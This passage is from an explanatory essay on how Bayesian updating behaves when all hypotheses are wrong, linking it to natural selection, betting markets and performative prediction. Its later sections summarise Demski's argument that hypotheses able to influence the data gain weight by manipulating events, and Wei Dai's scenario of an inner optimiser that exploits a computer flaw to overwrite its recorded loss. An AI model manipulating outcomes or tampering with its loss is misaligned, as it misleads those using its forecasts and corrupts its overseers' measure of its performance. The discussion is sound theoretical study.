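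If the hypotheses do include the truth, q still narrows to the right value, but more slowly than the Bayesian posterior. Lai and colleagues say that a 2025 theoretical analysis by McLatchie and colleagues reached the same conclusion. A whole distribution is also harder to compute than a few parameters, and the method assumes the observations are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. Jewson lists these predictive methods among the extensions of Bayesian updating in what he calls a new and fast-moving field.

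### When a good log loss hides bad regression

The Bayesian forecast is itself an average, and occasionally it is a good blend. Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where this made the regression poor. Their outcome Y was 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. The learner had 51 models, which used none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to 50. In one version of the experiment, the models were correct. In the other, about half of the observations were "easy" points, with Y and every variable exactly zero, and the noise in the remaining observations had twice the variance. All the models assumed equal noise everywhere, so all were now wrong. But the model with four variables still contained the correct relation between the variables and Y, and its best hypothesis was the closest to the truth in KL divergence.

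Bayesian averaging performed very well when the models were correct, but when they were wrong it put most of its weight on models with far too many variables. Its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the best achievable until around the 100th observation, and then slowly fell. The error took longer to come down with 100 variables than with 50.

The Bayesian forecast's log loss was excellent during the same period. After about 90 observations of one run, it was more than 30 nats ahead of the closest hypothesis, though its regret was not negative because some overfitted hypothesis had done even better. Averaging many overfitted hypotheses made the forecast very narrow at the easy points, where it gained a lot of log score. Its predictions for Y were wrong elsewhere, but it lost less there than it gained at the easy points. A lower expected log loss means a lower expected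 squared error for a single regression hypothesis with a given noise variance, but not necessarily for an average of hypotheses.

Grünwald and van Ommen repair the regression with a learning rate below one. For each observation, they average the hypotheses' losses using the updated weights at the time, and they choose the rate that would have given the lowest total of these averages. This penalises hypotheses that forecast well only in combination. With easy points in the data, their method needed about twice as many observations as it did when the models were correct, as one would expect if half the observations carry almost no information.

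Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy scores the hypotheses separately so that the weight will gather on good ones, whereas Lai and colleagues' method scores the average so that the forecast will be good. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about log loss should use ordinary Bayesian updating in their experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against Bayesian updating as a way to find the right regression, but not against its log loss.

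### Reacting less and less to new data

A learner can also approach the best blend by updating more cautiously. In the 1960s, psychologists described people who react too little to evidence with the rule

new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × Bayesian posterior,

where γ is 1 for a Bayesian. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study what happens if γ shrinks as the observations accumulate. They prove that, with probability one, the learner's forecast converges to the blend closest to the truth. "Closest" means that the KL divergence from the true process to the blend is as small as possible, so the blend has the lowest expected log loss of all weighted averages of the hypotheses. If some blend equals the true process, her forecasts converge to the truth.

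The theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses and possible observations, and data drawn independently from one fixed process. Every hypothesis must start with a positive weight and assign every possible observation a positive probability. The values of γ must sum to infinity, or the learner would in effect stop learning. They must also shrink slightly faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of observations. Both 1/n and 1/√n satisfy these conditions.

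We can see why it works by supposing that the woman has a weight of 0.8 on coin A, and so forecasts heads at 0.68, while the coin is actually fair. Bayes' rule would raise the weight to 0.941 after a head and lower it to 0.5 after a tail. The average of these is 0.721, so on average the weight moves back towards one half. In general, if w is the weight on A, f the forecast for heads and p the true probability of heads, the average posterior weight on A after one toss is

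w · [0.8p/f + 0.2(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

The expression in brackets is below one when f is above p, above one when f is below p, and exactly one when they are equal, so the average change always moves the forecast towards the truth. A Bayesian's jumps are too large for this to keep her forecast near the truth, and she spends most of her time near certainty. With γ = 0.01, the weight would move from 0.8 to only 0.801 or 0.797. Over many such steps, the chance movements largely cancel, leaving the average movement towards the truth.

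If γ stays constant, the weights may never settle. Bervoets and colleagues prove that when this constant is very small, the weights spend almost all their time near the best blends. Lowering the learning rate does not have this effect. A learning rate of one half reduces the odds after 55 heads from about a million to one to 1,024 to one, which still leaves almost all the weight on A. If one hypothesis is closest to the truth, its weight still goes to one at any constant learning rate above zero.

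This caution slows learning when one of the hypotheses is true. If coin A is the true one and γ is 1/(n + 1) on toss n, coin B will still have a weight of about 0.09 after 1,000 tosses, ignoring chance fluctuations. A Bayesian would have ruled B out long before. The order of the observations also affects the weights. With the same values of γ, a head followed by a tail leaves a weight of 0.539 on A, and a tail followed by a head leaves 0.461, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.5 in both cases.

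A learner can also forecast better without having better beliefs about the hypotheses. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states. A signal is high with probability 2/3 in the actual state, but the learner thinks the probability is 9/10 in that state and 1/10 in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the actual state, while the cautious learner ends with a weight of only 17/24 on it, because that blend predicts the signals correctly. If the learner swapped the two probabilities, the Bayesian would become certain of the wrong state, and the cautious learner would keep a weight of 7/24 on the actual one.

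### Adding the blend as a hypothesis

A Bayesian would reply to all these examples that the woman should have included the fair coin among her hypotheses. If A, B and a fair coin each have a prior weight of one third, the regret bound limits her loss on the 100 tosses to 69.3 + ln 3, or 70.4 nats, only 1.1 more than the blend's loss. The odds would favour the fair coin over A by nearly five million to one, so the updating that misled her before would now help her. If the coin had been A, including a fair coin would have added at most ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 nats to her loss.

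The reply even covers the cautious learner. Bervoets and colleagues show that her weights match those of a Bayesian who replaces each hypothesis with a mixture that gives weight γ to the hypothesis's own forecast and 1 − γ to the learner's current overall forecast. These substitute hypotheses change after every observation, so few people would sincerely hold them at the start. Still, choosing different hypotheses can have the same effect as changing the updating rule.

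The woman does not need to know in advance which blend is useful. If she spreads her prior evenly over every possible blend of A and B, her loss on the 100 tosses is again 70.4 nats, which is 1.6 more than the best blend in hindsight. The number of blends grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. If she considers only blends whose weights are multiples of a tenth, there are 11 for two hypotheses, 92,378 for ten and nearly 3 × 10²³ for a thousand. With equal priors, her regret against the best of them is at most 2.4, 11.4 and 54.0 nats respectively. Over a long sequence, 54 nats is small compared with the gain from a better blend, but no one could store a probability for every blend of a thousand hypotheses.

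Researchers who work on misspecification accept the reply in principle but doubt that it is practical. Yao and colleagues write that they would ideally build one larger model that contains all the others, but that this can take a lot of thought and computation. In one of their experiments, three regression models each used one of the three relevant variables. A Bayesian mixture model, which learns the blend and the models' parameters together, took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and predicted less well in samples of 4 to 50 observations. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the coin problem disappears if one allows every probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. Regression would require allowing every mixture of any number of normal distributions, which they consider impractical.

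Adding blends is also not enough if they all predict badly. If the woman's tosses alternate between heads and tails, every fixed blend of A and B loses an average of at least 0.693 nats per toss, although the sequence is perfectly predictable. She would need a hypothesis that the tosses alternate, which she might not think of. Solomonoff's mixture includes that hypothesis, along with every blend that a program can compute, but nobody can run the mixture itself.

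## Updating as selection among hypotheses

The woman's weights moved away from the best blend because Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis separately. Biologists use the same arithmetic to model natural selection, and have long disagreed about whether selection maximises fitness.

Their model is the discrete replicator equation, which describes a population of several types that breed true. Let x_i be the frequency of type i, and let f_i be its fitness, the average number of descendants each of its members leaves. Its frequency in the next generation is

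x_i′ = x_i · f_i / Σ_j x_j · f_j

The denominator is the mean fitness of the population. The formula is Bayes' rule with different names for the quantities, as Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently noticed.

| Bayesian updating | Natural selection | After one head |
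|---|---|---|
| Weight before the observation | Frequency of a type | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| Likelihood | Fitness | A 0.8, B 0.2 |
| Bayesian forecast's probability for the observation | Mean fitness | 0.5 |
| Weight after the observation | Frequency in the next generation | A 0.8, B 0.2 |

Suppose a population has half a million animals of type A and half a million of type B, and each type's fitness in a generation equals the likelihood of the matching coin, A or B, on that toss. After one head, 400,000 of type A and 100,000 of type B remain, so the population has halved and is 80% A. After heads, heads and tails, 80,000 animals remain, and the population is again 80% A. Its size is 0.08 of the original, which equals Z_n after three tosses because Z_n is the product of the mean fitnesses. The cumulative log loss of the Bayesian forecast, 2.526, is the natural logarithm of 12.5, the factor by which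 the population has shrunk. The weights give only the proportions of the two types, not the population's size.

Harper regards Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. In the general equation, the fitness of a type may depend on how common the other types are, but in Bayesian updating the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on the hypotheses' weights. Coin A, for example, gives heads a probability of 0.8 whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.99. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) draws the same distinction. Shalizi describes updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. Each toss can change which hypothesis is fitter, and no mutation adds a hypothesis that was missing from the start.

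### What an update is certain to improve

One thing always improves, or at least never gets worse. Let p̄ be the probability that the Bayesian forecast gave to an observation x. If we average the hypotheses' probabilities for the same observation again, using the updated weights w′, we get

Σ_h w′(h) · p_h(x) = Σ_h w(h) · p_h(x)² / p̄ = p̄ + Var(p_h(x)) / p̄.

The last step holds because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. For the first head, p̄ is 0.50 and the variance of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.09. The gain is 0.09/0.50 = 0.18, which raises the average from 0.50 to 0.68. The gain is zero only if every hypothesis with positive weight gave the observation the same probability.

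The new average of 0.68 is also the woman's forecast for heads on the next toss, but only because each coin's probability of heads is the same on every toss. The identity concerns the toss she has already seen. If the next toss lands tails, the update will have lowered her probability for tails from 0.5 to 0.32.

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced to study selection, separates the two effects. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to put natural selection, Bayesian updating and most methods of machine learning into a common form. It divides the change in any average into a part due to the new weights and a part due to new values:

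change in the average of v = Σ_h Δw(h) · v(h) + Σ_h w′(h) · Δv(h)

Let v(h) be the probability that h gives to whatever actually happens. If a tail follows the first head, the first part is again 0.18. The second part is 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.36, so the total is −0.18, the fall from 0.5 to 0.32. If a second head follows, the second part is zero and she keeps the whole gain. As Frank says, the equation is only a way of writing down change, so it cannot be used to predict which of these will happen.

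If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, the second part outweighs the first on every tail. The woman then loses 0.446 nats more on each pair of tosses than if she had never updated.

Shalizi remarks that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past likelihoods were no guide to future results. He assumes that each hypothesis's average log loss, relative to that of the true process, converges in the long run. Berk had shown that the posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. With further conditions on the prior, Shalizi extends this result to observations that depend on one another in complicated ways.

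His example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts from a fixed number of recent observations and never gives any outcome a probability of zero, so none of them is true. Hypotheses that use more observations keep displacing those that use fewer, so every hypothesis eventually loses its weight. With a suitable prior, the Bayesian forecast, which is a weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions, still converges to the true probabilities.

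Frank also finds that, among all changes to the weights of the same size, the Bayesian one gives the largest increase in the average probability of the observation just seen. He measures size by adding up (Δw)²/w over the hypotheses, a quantity called the squared Fisher–Rao length. Suppose the woman includes a fair coin, with equal priors on all three. After a head, Bayes' rule moves 0.2 of the weight from B to A and leaves the fair coin at one third, which raises the average by 0.120. A change of the same size that took equal amounts from B and the fair coin would raise it by only 0.104.

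This is a real but narrow optimum. Bayes' rule also fixes the size of the change, and a larger change would have raised the average further, up to 0.8 if all the weight had gone to A. The improvement is again on an observation that has already happened.

### Relative and absolute accuracy

Now suppose each toss comes with a ticket numbered from 1 to 10, and the ten numbers are equally likely under both hypotheses. The woman sees heads and ticket 7. The probability of this combination is 0.08 under coin A and 0.02 under coin B. Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the same as for heads alone.

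| Observation | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Posterior weights | Log loss of the Bayesian forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Heads and ticket 7 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.00 |

Multiplying every likelihood by the same factor leaves the posterior unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, make the same observation about the replicator equation, where only the ratios of the likelihoods affect the result. The posterior weights therefore depend on each hypothesis's accuracy relative to its rivals, not on its absolute accuracy.

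If the tickets are random, the extra 2.30 nats per toss are unavoidable. If every ticket is a 7, the woman could save 230 nats over 100 tosses by noticing this, but her weights on A and B would be the same as if the tickets were random. The regret bound would not show the missed saving either, because the extra loss is the same for the Bayesian forecast as for the best hypothesis.

Frank divides each likelihood by the mean, so that average relative fitness is one. On the first head, A has a relative fitness of 1.6 and B of 0.4. The update raises the average to 1.36, but rescaling for the next round brings it back to one, so by this measure the population never improves, however many rounds of selection it goes through.

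The woman can still measure how well she is doing in absolute terms by recording the denominator of Bayes' rule, which was 0.5 in one case and 0.05 in the other. She could also add a hypothesis whose performance she knows in advance, and Bayes' rule would then compare her other hypotheses with that fixed standard. In the earlier example of ten tails, where both coins favoured heads, if she had included a fair coin with the same prior weight as coin A, the posterior odds would have favoured the fair coin over coin A by about 9,500 to one.

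Ignoring absolute accuracy does no harm in itself as long as the hypotheses cannot affect the data. Let a be the prior weight of a hypothesis times its likelihood on all the data, and let r be the sum of the same products for its rivals. The hypothesis has posterior weight a/(a + r), and Z_n is a + r. On a given sequence, r is fixed, so a different version of the hypothesis can get a higher weight only by having a larger a, which also raises Z_n and lowers the Bayesian forecast's loss. For example, if coin A had given heads a probability of 0.85, its weight after one head would have been 0.81, and the forecast probability of that head would have been 0.525 instead of 0.5. But a hypothesis that could influence the data could also gain weight by making r smaller.

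Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* also distinguishes between judging the parts of a system and judging the whole. It describes Bayesian updates as a way of giving credit to good hypotheses. In the 1970s, John Holland designed learning systems made of many small rules, each of which earned credit for its own contribution. Some rules gained credit by activating useful rules, without contributing anything themselves. A rival school judged whole sets of rules by their overall performance. The essay compares ordinary Bayesian updating to this second approach, because updating scores whole hypotheses. The comparison is fair if each hypothesis is treated as a complete system competing with the others. But if the system is the Bayesian forecast, which combines all the hypotheses, then Bayes' rule gives credit to the parts.

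### Does natural selection maximise fitness?

R. A. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection closely resembles the variance identity. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection increases mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring. Biologists long thought the theorem was at best approximately true. In 1972, Price interpreted it as an exact statement about a partial change in mean fitness, the one selection would cause if the effects of the genes stayed the same.

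Grafen defends the theorem on this reading in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He argues that Fisher explained it poorly, but that the intuition behind it about the change in mean fitness due to changes in gene frequencies is simple and robust. On the same reading, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) find at most a tendency for mean fitness to increase in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*. Selection changes how common genes are, and a gene's effects usually depend on how common other genes are, so the tendency may never actually raise mean fitness.

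Selection can even lower mean fitness when fitness depends on frequency. Suppose animals in a population meet at random and either cooperate or defect. A cooperator leaves three offspring if it meets another cooperator and none if it meets a defector. A defector leaves four if it meets a cooperator and one if it meets another defector. If 90% of the animals cooperate, cooperators have a fitness of 2.7 and defectors 3.7, so mean fitness is 2.80. In the next generation, defectors increase from 10% to 13.2%. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.032, which is the variance in fitness (0.09) divided by mean fitness (2.80). But there are now fewer cooperators to meet, so both fitnesses fall and the mean drops to 2.74. Defectors continue to spread until they are the whole population and mean fitness is 1.

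Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites models in which a population settles at a stable point where its fitness is at a minimum. He also describes models in which mean fitness falls even though no animal's fitness depends on the others. This can happen because sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes. Bayesian updating does not have this problem because it does not recombine hypotheses.

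Ordinary Bayesian updating avoids the defectors' problem too, because likelihoods do not depend on the weights. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that in the example, defecting is better than cooperating whatever the other animal does, whereas no hypothesis can do better than another on every outcome, because each one's probabilities sum to one. If hypothesis A gives heads a higher probability than hypothesis B does, it must give tails a lower one. They prove that the standard replicator dynamics for two-player games can be written as Bayesian updating only if neither player has a strategy that dominates in this way. The analogy between hypotheses and animals therefore fails in some of the cases where selection does the most damage.

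Birch distinguishes several claims that people make when they say that selection maximises fitness, and argues in *Fitness Maximization* (2017) that none of them entails any other. One is that selection always moves a population towards higher mean fitness. Another is that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is as high as possible. A third is that every organism in a population at a stable equilibrium has the characteristics that are best for its own fitness, given what the others do.

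Each of these has a counterpart for hypotheses. The claim that every update makes the next forecast more accurate fails whenever a tail follows the first head. The claim that the weights settle only where the combined forecast is as accurate as possible fails when the class is misspecified. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, all the weight goes to A, although a blend of A and B predicts better. The claim about individuals holds up best, because the weight does gather on the most accurate single hypothesis if past accuracy is a guide to future accuracy.

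The second failure has a biological interpretation. If the coin is fair, a population of type A or type B alone shrinks in the long run to an average of 0.4 of its size per toss, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2. A population with equal numbers of both types shrinks to 0.5 of its size per toss, but selection makes the numbers unequal after the first toss. A new type whose offspring were always half A and half B, whatever their parents were like, would keep the balance and shrink more slowly than either. Adding this type corresponds to adding the blend as a hypothesis.

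Okasha and Paternotte also insist on separating the fitness of individuals from that of the population. Animals that each do what is best for themselves can leave the population worse off, as the defectors do, and mean fitness can be at its highest when some individuals could do better elsewhere. They make this point about Grafen's larger project, Formal Darwinism, which aims to justify treating organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Grafen proves links between changes in gene frequencies and optimal choices by individuals.

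Okasha and Paternotte object that these links hold even when selection cannot produce the best organism. The fittest individuals may have two different versions of a gene, as with the sickle-cell gene, where people with one copy are resistant to malaria. Some of their children will not inherit both versions, so less fit individuals remain in the population indefinitely. The links still hold in that case, so they cannot show that selection generally produces well-designed organisms. The identities that connect Bayes' rule with log loss have the same limitation, because they hold however bad the forecasts are.

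According to the abstract of the book chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Fisher's theorem makes selection an optimising process only in a weak sense, and even where selection does increase fitness, it does not usually take the steepest route. Frank's result does not settle this, since which route is steepest depends on how one measures distance. Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a maximisation principle that theory alone could establish for every case. He recommends finding principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved. This seems the right approach for Bayesian updating too. Someone who says that updating improves a learner's forecasts should be able to explain why, in that learner's situation, the hypotheses that predicted well before will do so again.

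### A market that updates

A betting market can carry out Bayes' rule without anyone in it calculating a posterior. Suppose two bettors have £50 each. One is sure that the coin is A and the other that it is B. Each divides all her money between heads and tails in proportion to her probabilities. J. L. Kelly proposed this strategy in 1956, and it maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. The first bettor puts £40 on heads and £10 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The winning bets share the £100.

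Half of the money is on heads, so a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 50p. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor's £40 becomes £80 and the second's £10 becomes £20. Their shares of the wealth are now 0.8 and 0.2, the posterior weights of A and B. If they bet again in the same way, a ticket on heads will cost 68p, the Bayesian forecast. In general, a bettor with wealth W(h) stakes W(h) · p_h(x) on the outcome x that occurs and receives that stake divided by the price. The price is the average of the bettors' probabilities for x, weighted by wealth, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule when the prior weights are the bettors' shares of the wealth.

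*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) uses this equivalence to show that the market's log loss stays close to that of its best bettor. This is the regret bound expressed in money. A bettor who starts with £50 of the £100 can at most double her wealth, so the market's log loss can exceed hers by at most ln 2.

They also consider bettors who stake only a fixed fraction of their wealth. Such a bettor behaves as if she staked all her wealth using probabilities between her own and the market's. If every bettor stakes the same fraction, their shares of the wealth follow the cautious rule from the previous section, which moves the weights only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior.

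The total wealth in this market never changes, so it does not measure the bettors' absolute accuracy. If they also bet on the numbered tickets, heads with ticket 7 would cost 5p, and the first bettor would again finish with £80 and the second with £20. They would notice that their forecasts were poor only if they bet against an outsider who knew that the ticket was always a 7.

Wealth depends on how people bet as well as what they believe. A bettor who correctly believes that heads has a probability of 0.8, and who wants the highest expected winnings, will stake everything on heads whenever a ticket costs less than 80p, and the first tail will ruin her. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley found that rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for an investor to survive. Among investors who save at the same rate, the market favours those who maximise the expected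 logarithm of their wealth and have accurate beliefs. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they showed that if people can trade on every event and are equally patient, wealth moves towards those whose beliefs are closest to the truth. If people cannot trade on some events, those with inaccurate beliefs may drive out those with accurate ones.

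## When hypotheses can influence what they predict

A hypothesis that can affect the data can gain weight without predicting any better, by causing events that its rivals predict badly. Demski argued, in the post where he put "optimize" in quotation marks, that Bayes' rule favours such hypotheses even when they make the whole system less accurate.

Demski begins with an example from evolution, a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. If everyone used to leave 1 offspring on average, and carriers now leave 0.9 while everyone else leaves 0.8, the gene spreads as the population shrinks. He adds that we are lucky it is usually hard for a gene to do this. He takes the phrase "evolving to extinction" from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and admits that it is hyperbole when applied to a Bayesian learner, since nothing in Demski's model corresponds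 to extinction.

The model is a Bayesian predictor with a large, fixed set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs forecasts and can also write to diagnostic logs, which people read. The logs are a side channel, meaning a way for a hypothesis to affect the world other than through its official forecasts. For example, a hypothesis could print stock tips in the logs, and people might act on them.

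A hypothesis gains weight if its messages lead people to do something to which it assigns a high probability and the other hypotheses assign a low one. Messages that help every hypothesis predict equally well do not change the weights. If every hypothesis's probability for what happens rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the common factor still cancels in Bayes' rule. Demski concludes that the system would eventually be dominated by hypotheses that make events as hard as possible for the system to predict, as long as at least one hypothesis can predict them.

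### Four days of manipulation

Demski gives no numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each day is either ordinary or odd, and a system has a thousand equally weighted hypotheses. Without interference, every day is ordinary, and every hypothesis gives an ordinary day a probability of 0.9. Then suppose one hypothesis, the manipulator, produces messages that make every day odd. It gives an odd day a probability of 0.6, while the others still give it 0.1.

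| Days so far | Weight of the manipulator | System's cumulative log loss | Loss if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 4.57 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 6.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 8.38 | 0.42 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 12.02 | 1.05 |

The manipulator's own loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511 nats a day, so it predicts worse than it would have in a calm world. But its rivals' losses rise to 2.303 nats a day, so its odds against them grow sixfold each day, and after four days it has 56% of the weight. Once it has nearly all the weight, the system still loses 0.511 nats a day, almost five times what it would have lost if the manipulator had done nothing.

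The regret bound holds throughout. After four days, the system's loss is 6.34 nats higher than the manipulator's, within the limit of ln 1,000, or 6.91. But the bound applies only to the sequence that occurred, so it doesn't include the loss the system would have avoided on ordinary days.

The example assumes that people act on the manipulator's messages from the start, when its weight is only 0.001. Demski supposes instead that people pay more attention to the logs of more probable hypotheses. Suppose the chance that people act on a message equals the manipulator's weight. If the manipulator can tell in advance when they will act, and on other days makes the same ordinary-day forecast as its rivals, it takes an average of about 1,200 days to reach 56%, including about 1,000 days of waiting for its first success.

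If the hypothesis cannot predict when it will have influence, and forecasts an odd day at 0.6 every time, each ordinary day divides its odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. It then has to succeed on more than 31% of days to gain weight in the long run, and from a starting weight of 0.001 it would almost certainly shrink towards zero. Demski's argument therefore requires a hypothesis that has influence before it has much weight, or that can predict when it will have influence.

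Demski compares the problem to one in betting markets. In the example, a ticket that pays £1 if the first day is odd would cost about 10p. A bettor who stakes 60% of her money on such tickets, and the rest on an ordinary day, can multiply her wealth by six by making the day odd. Demski notes that a prediction market on the lifespans of public figures is also an assassination market, because causing a death is easier than predicting one.

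### Can a hypothesis do anything?

One reader of the post was confused by the idea that a hypothesis could "want" a better score. In probability theory a hypothesis is an event, so it never changes and cannot act. Demski replied that in a working system with a rich set of hypotheses, each one could be code that does various things. By "want" he meant only that hypotheses with a certain effect tend to gain weight, so the ones with the most weight are more likely to have that effect. This is enough for the example, since the manipulator's odds grow sixfold a day whatever the reason for its messages.

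Another reader thought Demski had described a bad implementation, with players in place of hypotheses. The reader argued that the logs are meant to make the system transparent, and that real transparency would probably prevent manipulation. Demski asked whether we would really have to give up diagnostic logs to have proper hypotheses, and noted that even brains have side channels, such as the signals an EEG picks up. More importantly, he replied that the problem does not require a side channel. If people use the forecasts to make decisions in complicated ways, hypotheses can affect each other's scores through the consequences of those decisions. He had used the logs because the results are harder to see clearly in a case without them.

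A third reader doubted that this was a fault, because one part of a system can do better than the rest only if it has true information about the world that the rest lacks. The reader conceded that this looks wrong if the part has manufactured that information, like someone who wins a trivia contest about a story she wrote herself. This describes the problem in the example well, since the manipulator has information that its rivals lack only because its own messages made the days odd.

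Demski also applied the argument, more tentatively, to neural networks. On one view, a large network works like a collection of smaller ones, and training mostly strengthens those that already predict well. When a reader asked how the smaller networks could compete over a fixed set of training data, Demski agreed that his argument is irrelevant if the data offer no opportunity for manipulation. The argument applies most directly to systems that keep learning from events they have affected.

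### Manipulation that helps every hypothesis

Demski had argued almost the opposite in the first post of the sequence, also called *Partial Agency*. There he claimed that training a system to predict gives it little reward for manipulating the data. Suppose a system could give a slightly worse answer to one question to make a later question much easier. Training penalises whatever produced the worse answer. When the easy question arrives, training rewards whatever answers it well, whether or not that part helped to make it easy. Demski says the parts that get the reward without taking the penalty are like parasites.

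Another invented example shows how this works under Bayes' rule. Questions come in pairs, and a system has two hypotheses, an honest one and a manipulator. On the first question, the honest hypothesis assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the manipulator assigns it 0.6. If the manipulator has more than half the weight, its distorted answer makes the second question easy, and both hypotheses assign the right answer to that question a probability of 0.99. Otherwise the second question is hard, and both assign its right answer 0.5.

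The system's log loss is at most 0.521 nats per pair while the manipulation works, and at least 0.799 when it doesn't. But the manipulator's odds fall by a third on every pair, because it does worse than the other hypothesis on the first question and equally well on the second. Even if it starts with a weight of 0.9, its weight is below 0.5 after six pairs. The manipulation then stops, although the system predicted better with it.

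Demski made the same argument about Solomonoff's mixture, in reply to a commenter who thought the effect came from treating data points as independent. The mixture's score for a hypothesis doesn't depend on how much that hypothesis influenced the forecast. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions and takes into account how useful a strategy is over time, so it can favour a strategy that causes a loss now but a gain later.

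The two arguments are consistent because Bayesian updating depends only on differences between the hypotheses' losses. In the first example, most of the added loss falls on the manipulator's rivals. In the second, all of it falls on the manipulator, while its rival shares the benefit. A manipulating hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicts the results better than its rivals do, whether or not the system as a whole benefits.

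Demski recognised an exception to his argument about parasites. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Other parts could not easily exploit its strategy, because they would not know enough. He still thought it good that ordinary training misses some opportunities to predict better, since we want predictions to match the world rather than the world to be changed to match the predictions.

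Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, objected that this covers only the manipulation of later questions. Dai argued that training could produce an inner optimiser whose goal is a low value in the computer memory that stores the loss. It would answer well while that was the easiest way to lower the value. If it became capable enough, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the computer, and then overwrite the recorded loss or the correct answer. One reply was that training would more probably produce simpler goals. Dai answered that simpler goals would do less well given varied data and enough computing power. Demski agreed with the objection and accepted that a system that ignores later questions may still change the world to fit its present answer.

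### Forecasts that change their own chances

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts without any tampering. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability q that a concert will sell out, and a higher figure encourages more people to buy tickets. The chance of a sell-out is then f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best one given the outcomes it causes. Under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast equals the resulting chance. If forecasting q makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5q, then q = 0.3 + 0.5q, so the stable forecast is 0.6. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when we score each possible forecast on the outcomes it would cause.

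| Forecast | Resulting chance of a sell-out | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| 0.825 | 0.713 | 0.638 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.800 | infinite | 0.200 |

The forecast with the lowest log loss is about 0.825, although concerts then sell out only 71% of the time. The Brier score is lowest at a forecast of 1. Both scores are strictly proper, but that property assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Here a newspaper that cared only about its score would exaggerate, by an amount that depended on which score was used.

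We can see why by writing the expected log loss as

S(q) = −f(q) ln q − (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q).

A small change in q affects S by changing both the forecast and the chance of a sell-out. At the stable forecast the first effect is zero, because log loss is strictly proper. The slope of S is then f′(q) · ln((1 − q)/q), where f′(q) is the rate at which the chance rises with the forecast. At 0.6 this is 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.203, so raising the forecast slightly lowers the loss. The slope is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the chance, or if the stable forecast is 0.5.

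Bayesian updating leads to the stable forecast in this example. Suppose the newspaper has two hypotheses, one that concerts sell out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.825, and it publishes the Bayesian forecast. Even if nearly all the weight starts on 0.825, at most about 71% of concerts sell out in the long run, and the 0.6 hypothesis has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a sellout is below 72%. The weight therefore moves to 0.6, slowly at first, and the newspaper's expected loss rises from 0.638 to 0.673 nats per concert. Each update compares how well the hypotheses predicted the outcome, without adjusting for how the forecast affected it.

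The titles of two later LessWrong posts that link to *Partial Agency* state the two halves of this result: "Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points" (2022) and "Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions" (2023). A fixed point is a stable forecast, and a stop-gradient is a training method that adjusts the forecast while ignoring its effect on the outcome.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

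Philosophers have studied the same problem for private beliefs. In 2013 Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a person's degree of belief changes the chances. Konek and Levinstein discuss three of them.

- In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed.
- In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence. If she believes with probability x that he will promote her, the chance that he does is 1 − x.
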